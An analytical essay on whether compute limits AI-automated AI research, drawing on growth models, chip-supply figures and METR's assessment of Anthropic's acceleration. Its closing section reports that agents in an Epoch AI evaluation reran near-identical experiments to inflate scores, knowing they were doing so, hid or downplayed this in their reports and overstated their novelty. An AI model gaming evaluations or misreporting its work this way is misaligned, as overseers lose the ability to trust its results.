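A more direct way to measure how well researchers can replace compute is to vary the amount of each and see how the results change. Researchers at Epoch AI proposed in 2025 to assign compute budgets at random and compare how much each researcher achieves. They also wanted more tests of whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. But testing a method at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which very few companies can afford.

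Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign both staff and experiment compute to research teams. They expect this to be expensive, so they also propose a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of people. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

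The survey would help show which input is scarcer now, but it would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labor speeds up research by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 if σ is 1. Multiplying labor by 100 speeds it up by a factor of about 2 if σ is 0.5 and 10 if σ is 1. A company cannot hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it could run 100 times as many agents on a small research problem, so the version with AI labor would be much more informative.

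Some of the tools for this now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an AI agent gets a fixed budget to improve a model and decides how much to spend on generating data, training and evaluation. Every call to these services returns its cost, and when the money runs out the environment stops even a training run in progress. Researchers can change the budget while holding everything else fixed to measure how much more an agent achieves with a larger one. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary the number or ability of the agents separately.

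Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR test that compared spending on agents with spending on people to speed up the training of a small language model. Based on interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that their labor cost roughly $2,500 for every 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

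That looks like a bottleneck, but the test does not identify which one. The agents' costs included their own inference compute and the chips for their experiments, and the curve came from a single run. The agents may have run out of good ideas, or their ideas may have needed larger experiments. Repeating the test with only the experiment budget increased tenfold, and then with only the number of agents increased tenfold, would help separate the two explanations.

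## Waiting for runs to finish and for chips to be made

Even if a company could learn everything it needed from small experiments, it would still have to wait for each one to finish, and it would still need chips to run them on. Spending more money can help with both, but a calculation that depends on an earlier one can't start until that one finishes, and the company can't run experiments on chips that haven't been made yet.

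### Steps that have to follow one another

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data using the parameters from the previous step, so a step cannot begin until the one before it finishes. This dependence is a large part of what Trammell means by serial depth.

Suppose a run takes a million steps of five seconds each, or about 58 days. With more chips, the company can split each batch into smaller pieces and shorten the step, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. It can also use bigger batches so that the run needs fewer steps, though beyond a certain size bigger batches stop helping much. At one second per step, the million-step run takes about 12 days. Finishing the run in an hour would require steps of less than four thousandths of a second.

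Trammell shows that researchers can't avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use the results of one round of experiments to choose the next, much as CORONA's engineers had to get past one fault before they could see the next.

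### How many rounds fit in a year

The experiments that Anthropic's agents ran on small models took between half an hour and two hours each. Companies rarely publish how long their largest runs take. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assumed 100 days for a very large run.

The table shows how many rounds fit in a year if each depends on the one before, with and without a two-day pause between rounds for people to study the results and write the next experiment.

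| Length of a run | Rounds a year with no pause | Rounds a year with a two-day pause | Speedup from removing the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 179 | 49 |
| 1 week | 52 | 41 | 1.29 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3.9 | 1.02 |

Agents that think instantly would transform research that depends on hour-long runs but hardly change research that depends on three-month runs. The three-month case is similar to Moderna's vaccine, where instant design would have saved almost no time.

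A real company has work in all three rows at once. During one three-month run, its agents could complete 2,190 rounds of hour-long experiments, and the long run delays only the questions that need a model of that size. It is uncertain how many questions need one, which also makes it hard to count useful near-frontier experiments. If small runs predict large ones well, most of the research can proceed at the pace of the first row.

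The table also assumes that researchers learn nothing until a run ends. In practice, they can watch a run as it goes and restart it from a saved copy after fixing a problem.

### Working in parallel

Running experiments side by side helps only if the experiments are different. Two factories that make the same product produce twice as much of it as one, but Trammell points out that two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. A larger group therefore needs some way to divide the work and to share and combine the results.

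Trammell calls these methods and tools parallelization technology. One of his examples is the software that Anthropic developed for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the research that actually contributes to progress is limited by whichever is scarcer:

effective research = min(R, P)

R is the amount of research input, and P is the amount that the available parallelization technology can use. Standard growth models leave out P. They may allow for some duplicated work, as Whitfill and Wu's exponent λ does, but in these models enough research effort can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

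Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly P grows. In an invented example, software quality doubles in the first 12 months. Each doubling lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips but takes 50% more research than the last. P is just large enough at the start.

| Growth in P with each doubling of software quality | Months taken by the first five doublings | Outcome |
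|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| 1.7-fold | 12, 10.6, 9.3, 8.2, 7.3 | Slower explosion |
| 1.5-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |

In the first row, P keeps up with the number of researchers. In the second, it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty of the research. In the last, it grows only as fast as the difficulty. Automation may still raise the growth rate in that case, but growth does not keep accelerating.

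Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger constraint. That makes the historical record less useful for predicting an explosion. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, neither his model nor the standard one predicts an explosion on fixed inputs. If it has improved faster, the standard model predicts one, but Trammell's gives no clear prediction without a measurement of how P grows.

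Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of an agent can start with the same knowledge and notes, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump in P when machines take over from people. But the jump happens only once, and a fast-growing population of agents could eventually use up the gain.

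Easy copying also has a drawback, because identical agents tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to train more varied agents eventually, and Anthropic's experiment with nine agents suggests that even a loosely worded starting direction helps.

Agents may also develop better research judgment, which would speed up research by reducing the number of rounds needed. In the three-month row of the table, needing two rounds instead of four saves six months. Adding more agents could not save that time if each round still had to wait for the previous one to finish.

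There is very little evidence on how P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing what they achieve in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point, researchers could separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of the problem getting harder.

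### Shortening a training run

A software intelligence explosion would require training many generations of models in a short time. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider training time and limited compute for experiments the two main obstacles. They think training time will slow progress but may not prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A company could use some of that efficiency to finish runs sooner.

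Suppose the first run takes three months and each generation of algorithms is four times as efficient as the last. The company could make each run half as long as the one before and still double its effective compute. The runs would take 3 months, 1.5 months, about three weeks and so on, and their total would never exceed six months. If each run were only 10% shorter than the one before, the first five would take just over a year, and the total would approach 30 months.

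The arithmetic shows that long runs need not stop acceleration, but in the example the researchers have to find another fourfold gain before each run, in less and less time. The company also has to divide each gain between shortening the run and making the model more capable. Some improvements reduce the computation in each step but not the number of steps, so they may save chips without saving much time.

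A company does not always have to train a model from scratch, though. Changes like those Claude Sonnet 5 made to an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 avoid the long main training run, but a new design for the whole model still requires one.

### Production, one step behind

The chips that run experiments are physical products. A working AI computer needs processors, memory, packaging that joins the two, a building with cooling, and electrical power. If research runs short of compute, it must again wait for factories, though indirectly, because they make the hardware that runs the experiments.

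The factories' output is growing quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, where he works, estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

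Growth can be much faster for a single product. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a shift to more powerful chips.

The biggest difference from Oak Ridge is that a large stock of chips already exists. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and no chips wore out, 40% of all the computing power ever sold would be more than a year old. If production halted, AI companies would still have all the chips they had already bought. Oak Ridge started with almost nothing, and a bomb could not be built until all the uranium for it was ready. A company with a twentieth of the chips it wants can still run roughly a twentieth of the experiments, and it can use the same chips again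 the next day.

A growing stock of compute also raises the CES function's ceiling on the pace of research. If experiment compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from about 6 times today's pace to about 14 times after one year and 35 times after two. Harder problems would absorb some of the gain, but research could still speed up a great deal. Unlike an explosion on fixed hardware, this speedup would depend on factories making more chips.

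Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. If the gap lasted three years, the world could run about 5.5 times as many of today's agents for each unit of computing capacity as it can now. Experiments would then become scarcer relative to the agents available to run them, although better memory and communication also help with some experiments.

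### What is in short supply

Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Anthropic has paid extra to avoid waiting for compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About half went on short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. It plans to replace them with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centers open. In October it agreed to lease a large supply of Broadcom chips, but deliveries will not start until 2027.

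This premium is good evidence that compute is scarce, but it doesn't show which part is scarcest, because a cloud company rents out the chips, the building and the power together. Part of the premium may be the usual markup for a short contract. Anthropic also needs the capacity for its customers as well as its researchers, so the premium alone can't show that it is short of compute for experiments.

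Some parts of the supply take much longer to build than others. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data center in just over four months, while finishing a similar project in 16 months would usually count as very impressive. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years. Berg and Ho still expected chips to limit a national project more than power would for some time, because the government could direct power to it from existing and already planned plants. A private company has no such authority and may find power harder to get than chips.

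For now, one company can expand its compute much faster than chip factories expand. Anthropic's compute bill was 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue in the second quarter, or about $5.6 billion, up nearly 80% in three months. Some of that increase came from higher prices for short-term compute. Over a longer period, Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's growth is threefold a year.

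This is possible because the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

That room will run out if the companies keep growing faster than the supply. Suppose they use 40% of the world's compute and expand fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold. They would use 62% after one year and 95% after two. After that, they could grow only as fast as new chips arrived. The comparison with Oak Ridge may therefore become more accurate, because the companies can now outbid other buyers but will eventually have to wait for factories to make more chips.

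### Moving chips from customers to research

A company that already has chips can also switch them to different work. The Manhattan Project similarly borrowed silver from the Treasury, but there was no enriched uranium in use elsewhere for it to borrow.

Anthropic already gives most of its compute to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

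This limits what Anthropic could gain by abandoning its customers. If a third of its compute serves them and the rest goes to research, moving that third to research would increase research compute by half. That equals about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year, and the company could do it only once. It would also lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A company whose customers used most of its chips could gain more, but it would give up more revenue.

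Smaller shifts are easier, and the company makes them all the time. Podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning* reports that the company's managers meet every day to decide how to divide the compute. In Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says that Anthropic always keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing new models, although this can make serving customers harder. Some chips therefore seem to be reserved for research even when there aren't enough, which fits the view that experiments are valuable. But new models also bring in customers, so the policy would make sense even for a company that did not expect an explosion.

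Contracts can also prevent a developer from moving chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers, the developer may have no right to use those chips for research.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from July 13 to 20, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, and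 safety work used about 6%.

At 12% of Anthropic's current R&D compute, AI-driven work could grow about eightfold before it used all of it. Well before that, it would compete with the experiments and training runs that people direct. However, the 12% figure comes from a single week in July, which is weak evidence of a trend, and the share may have changed since.

Anthropic is interested in these figures partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. One option Anthropic discussed was limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This would slow research more if agents cannot make up for the lost compute. Partly for this reason, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate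 the effect of compute from that of AI labor.

### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho asked how far the US government could speed up AI if it spent on the scale of earlier crash programs. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of the country's annual output, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo program peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute, about a third of the Manhattan Project figure.

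They estimated that a project with Apollo's share of output could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many as the largest model of mid-2025 needed, and would put training runs about two years ahead of schedule. The project would use the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, drawing 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

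Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's AI compute under one organization would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring its training runs forward by about a year. That is about half of the two-year gain, and it would require no extra chips.

The other half is less certain. The spending in the estimate is close to what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's chips, so a large part of it might buy chips that others would have bought anyway. The estimate also leaves out the effect of so much demand on prices, and a war over Taiwan could make the chips much harder to get.

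Even with all the chips in place, the project would have to wait for training runs to finish. If the work could be divided perfectly, 27 million H100s would repeat the largest run of mid-2025 in about five hours, but that is unrealistic because some steps have to be done one after another. Berg and Ho also expect engineers to prepare for a run 500 times larger by doing a series of smaller runs to look for problems, and each of these takes time. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train, and needed much more human effort, than the company had expected.

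## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders have had to use prices, hiring and small experiments to estimate how much compute limits AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR spent inside the company that year, studying how much AI had sped up its research.

### METR at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's investigators, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, were at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March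 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores might have understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The other companies may also have sped up less.

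The estimate depends partly on unreleased models, whose scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it did.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

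These findings count against the idea that a shortage of compute has already stopped AI from speeding up research, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

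*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

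### From double the progress to ten times the labor

Linch argued that AI must have sped up research work by much more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate how much more. Some of Cotra's colleagues at METR wrote the assessment, but Cotra did not work on it or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that before the acceleration, training compute contributed t to the growth rate of effective compute and better algorithms contributed s. To double the total while t stays the same, algorithms have to contribute 2s + t, so they must improve faster by a factor of

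(2s + t)/s = 2 + t/s

Algorithms must now be improving three times as fast if they and training compute had contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had contributed twice as much. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which the two are about equally important, so the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labor. Under this assumption, making improvement two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labor.

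The requirement also grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. A faster pace needs faster growth in labor, and since Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, AI has to provide the extra labor. Cotra guesses that the researcher uplift is now about tenfold after several months of acceleration, though it could be substantially more or less.

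A tenfold uplift is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work in one. This would be more valuable than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate some of each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift similarly. With a fourfold uplift, a company would value AI assistance as much as having its technical staff work four hours in each hour without AI.

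The estimate of four to nine times the labor depends on how easily labor can replace experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor slightly more weight than Cotra does:

pace of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The table shows how much labor is needed under each assumption if experiment compute grows no faster than before. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the CES rows use equal weights.

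| Assumption | Labor needed for 2 times the pace | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, labor exponent 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal exponents | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the pace can approach twice its old level but never reach it. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, labor and compute are probably weaker complements than that row assumes. This conclusion would be less certain if the true acceleration were near the bottom of METR's range, or if Anthropic had been adding experiment compute faster than before.

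The evidence does little to distinguish between the other rows. With no extra compute, ten times the labor makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast if labor's exponent is 0.55, and about 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. If algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress, overall progress would be about 2.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.7 times as fast in the second. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between the two, and its confidence interval includes both. Even ρ = −1 would give 1.4, only just outside the interval.

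### Estimates of researcher uplift

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. Cotra thinks this fits the tenfold estimate surprisingly well. But earlier estimates from 2026 were much lower.

Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with that, a Cobb–Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

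Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly depends on whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. It stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions. If they are strong complements, researchers don't benefit much from extra code, so they would have produced eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers would have moved most of their time into coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the extra code.

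Two better reasons to doubt the eightfold figure itself are that AI may write longer code to do the same job, and that researchers may now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In Kwa's opinion, the uplift from coding alone was about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagreed.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast (all figures are medians). The table compares the estimates and uses Greenblatt's formula to show how much each uplift would speed up research if compute stayed fixed.

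| Estimate | Basis | Uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, published in May | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff, March | Median self-reported output | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kwa, July | Code merged per day | about 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Cotra, November | Calculation from the overall acceleration | about 10 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic staff, reported in November | Informal self-reports | about 12 | 3.9 |

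AI models improved a lot between March and November, so some of the increase is probably real. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa cites an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought a survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

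The staff may also have been reporting the gain in speed, which METR expects to be larger than the gain in value. If the two were related as in METR's survey, a twelvefold gain in speed would correspond to about a six- to eightfold gain in value. The staff's figure of twelve is therefore only weak support for Cotra's figure of ten, which was itself a rough guess.

### Faster researchers and more compute

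Cotra's calculation assumes that labor grew faster than before but experiment compute did not. Tadepalli thinks a company would be foolish to let that happen. When researchers have more ideas to test, chips for experiments become more valuable, so the company should buy more of them or move some from other work.

With L for labor and C for compute, Greenblatt's formula says that one extra unit of compute raises the pace of research by

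0.45 × (L/C)^0.55

Suppose this gain was just worth the price of a chip before AI started to help. If AI then makes labor K times as productive, an extra chip becomes worth more than it costs, and the company should add compute until L/C returns to its old value. By then compute has also grown K-fold, and research is K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%.

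According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli used the same proportions to divide the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. This gives 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

Tadepalli's argument makes compute look more important, and it also suggests that AI may have sped up researchers less than Cotra thinks. If compute has kept up with labor, doubling or tripling the pace of progress takes only two to three times the labor at first, instead of four to nine. Harder ideas would raise the requirement again, but the staff's twelvefold figure becomes more difficult to reconcile with the progress METR measured.

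METR's findings do not rule this out. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it did not say the same about R&D compute. METR also did not foresee a significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli accepts this, but thinks it is because Anthropic can get more chips. Groves similarly doubled the electromagnetic complex at Oak Ridge when he learned that a bomb needed more material. A company may avoid a bottleneck by continually expanding its supply of a scarce resource, even if that resource remains just as important.

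Some remarks by Anthropic's staff support this interpretation. One researcher said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another said "claudification" let them try many more experiments at once. A researcher also said the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. One would expect such remarks if AI had sped up coding so much that it no longer limited the pace of research. But the researcher named ideas as well as compute, and a few remarks aren't enough to tell how much faster the work would go with more of either.

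### How much credit compute deserves

The main weakness in Tadepalli's accounting is the assumption that each additional chip costs the same as the last. A company that wants many more chips quickly may have to pay higher prices or take chips from valuable work. It would then buy less compute than the simple calculation gives, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

If each doubling of compute multiplies the cost of the next chip by 2^m, labor's share of the combined effect under Greenblatt's formula is

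(0.55 + m)/(1 + m)

| Increase in the cost of the next chip with each doubling of compute | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 85% | 68% |

The last column assumes that other causes account for 20% of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculated that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which matches the middle column. If labor and compute are complements, he found that AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold.

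Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, which suggests that the cost isn't constant. The size of the premium is not public. A 2.5-fold increase with every doubling would be very steep, but even a 1.5-fold increase would give AI more than half of the credit, so Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50% depends heavily on nearly constant costs.

Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to get 80% of the combined credit, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because allocating compute is one of the most important decisions a leading AI company makes.

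Giving labor a much larger exponent, such as 0.9, would also favor AI. But if a company spends efficiently, the exponents in a Cobb–Douglas function should match each input's share of the cost. Epoch AI's estimates put spending on staff below spending on R&D compute, so labor's exponent should be lower than 0.55.

These calculations show what a sensible company would have done, which may differ from what Anthropic did. Anthropic's R&D compute certainly grew, but the calculations require it to have grown faster than it did before the acceleration, and the public figures don't go back far enough to show whether it did.

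Anthropic might also have expanded its research compute because it could finally afford to, even if its researchers had not become any faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes Anthropic's revenue as growing about tenfold a year and notes that more revenue means more money for compute.

METR and Tadepalli may not disagree as much as their percentages suggest. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company responds with 2.5 times the compute. Greenblatt's formula gives these results:

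| Situation | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor the extra compute | 1.0 |
| AI, but no extra compute | 1.7 |
| The extra compute, but no AI | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 |

If the company would not have bought the chips without AI, then AI caused the whole increase from 1.0 to 2.5. But with AI and no extra chips, the pace would have reached only 1.7. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the compute that followed it. That is a reasonable way to measure what AI caused, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government limited compute.

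The choice could also affect Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets a threshold in the policy if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers faster fits both causes. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold.

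### Limits on research compute

Tadepalli thinks his accounting strengthens the case for limiting R&D compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed caps on both R&D and training compute. A cap could prevent much of the acceleration if companies need more experiments to benefit from faster researchers, but it would do little if AI could keep speeding up research without more chips.

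Suppose research labor becomes ten times as productive. If compute also grows tenfold, research goes ten times as fast. If a cap holds compute constant, research goes only about 3.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula and 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, so the cap prevents most of the speedup in both cases.

The two cases differ much more if labor grows a thousandfold. With compute capped, research would then be about 45 times as fast as today under Greenblatt's formula, but only about 5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, where the CES function limits the speedup to about 6 times. Depending on σ, a cap might therefore slow an acceleration without stopping it, or limit it quite tightly. METR's public evidence is not enough to determine σ.

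A cap would also remove the growth in compute that companies would have had anyway. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, enough to multiply effective research input by about 1.6 a year with no help from AI. If the cap covered inference compute for research, companies would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

Tadepalli estimates that compute caused 36% of the recent acceleration, but the case for a cap depends on how well labor can replace compute in the future, which the estimate doesn't measure. Compute could have contributed almost nothing to the past year's acceleration and still be essential to the next one, or the reverse.

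### Agents with plenty of compute

An AI company can also be short of good research judgment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to discover a useful new training method on their own. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no internet access. Each agent had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

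Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing it. Each agent's score was its improvement over a strong existing method, as a share of the human researchers' improvement.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower. The score fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that did not come from a genuine improvement. The agent also seemed to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

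The agents' use of their chips suggests that they lacked good ideas more than compute. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and took advantage of random variation in the scores. Even if a method is useless, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average if the scores are normally distributed. Records of their reasoning show that both agents understood that this would inflate their results. More compute would have let them run more experiments, but they were already using some of what they had on runs from which they could learn little.

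Both finding the right idea and implementing it were bottlenecks. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seemed to have memorized details of the paper during training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but none of the three matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

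InnovationEval is a single hard research problem. It compares agents with a successful paper, not with a typical group of researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Many human teams might also have failed to find something as good. The results show that a generous compute budget was not enough for these agents, but they do not show that compute would be unimportant to agents with better judgment. Such agents could think of many more experiments worth running, which would make chips more valuable.

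The results are also consistent with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas and let agents do much of the work, while the agents in InnovationEval had to do everything themselves. METR found that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

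Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the agents' research carefully. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. If people still have to check everything as companies run more agents, the time this takes could limit research even when there are enough chips.
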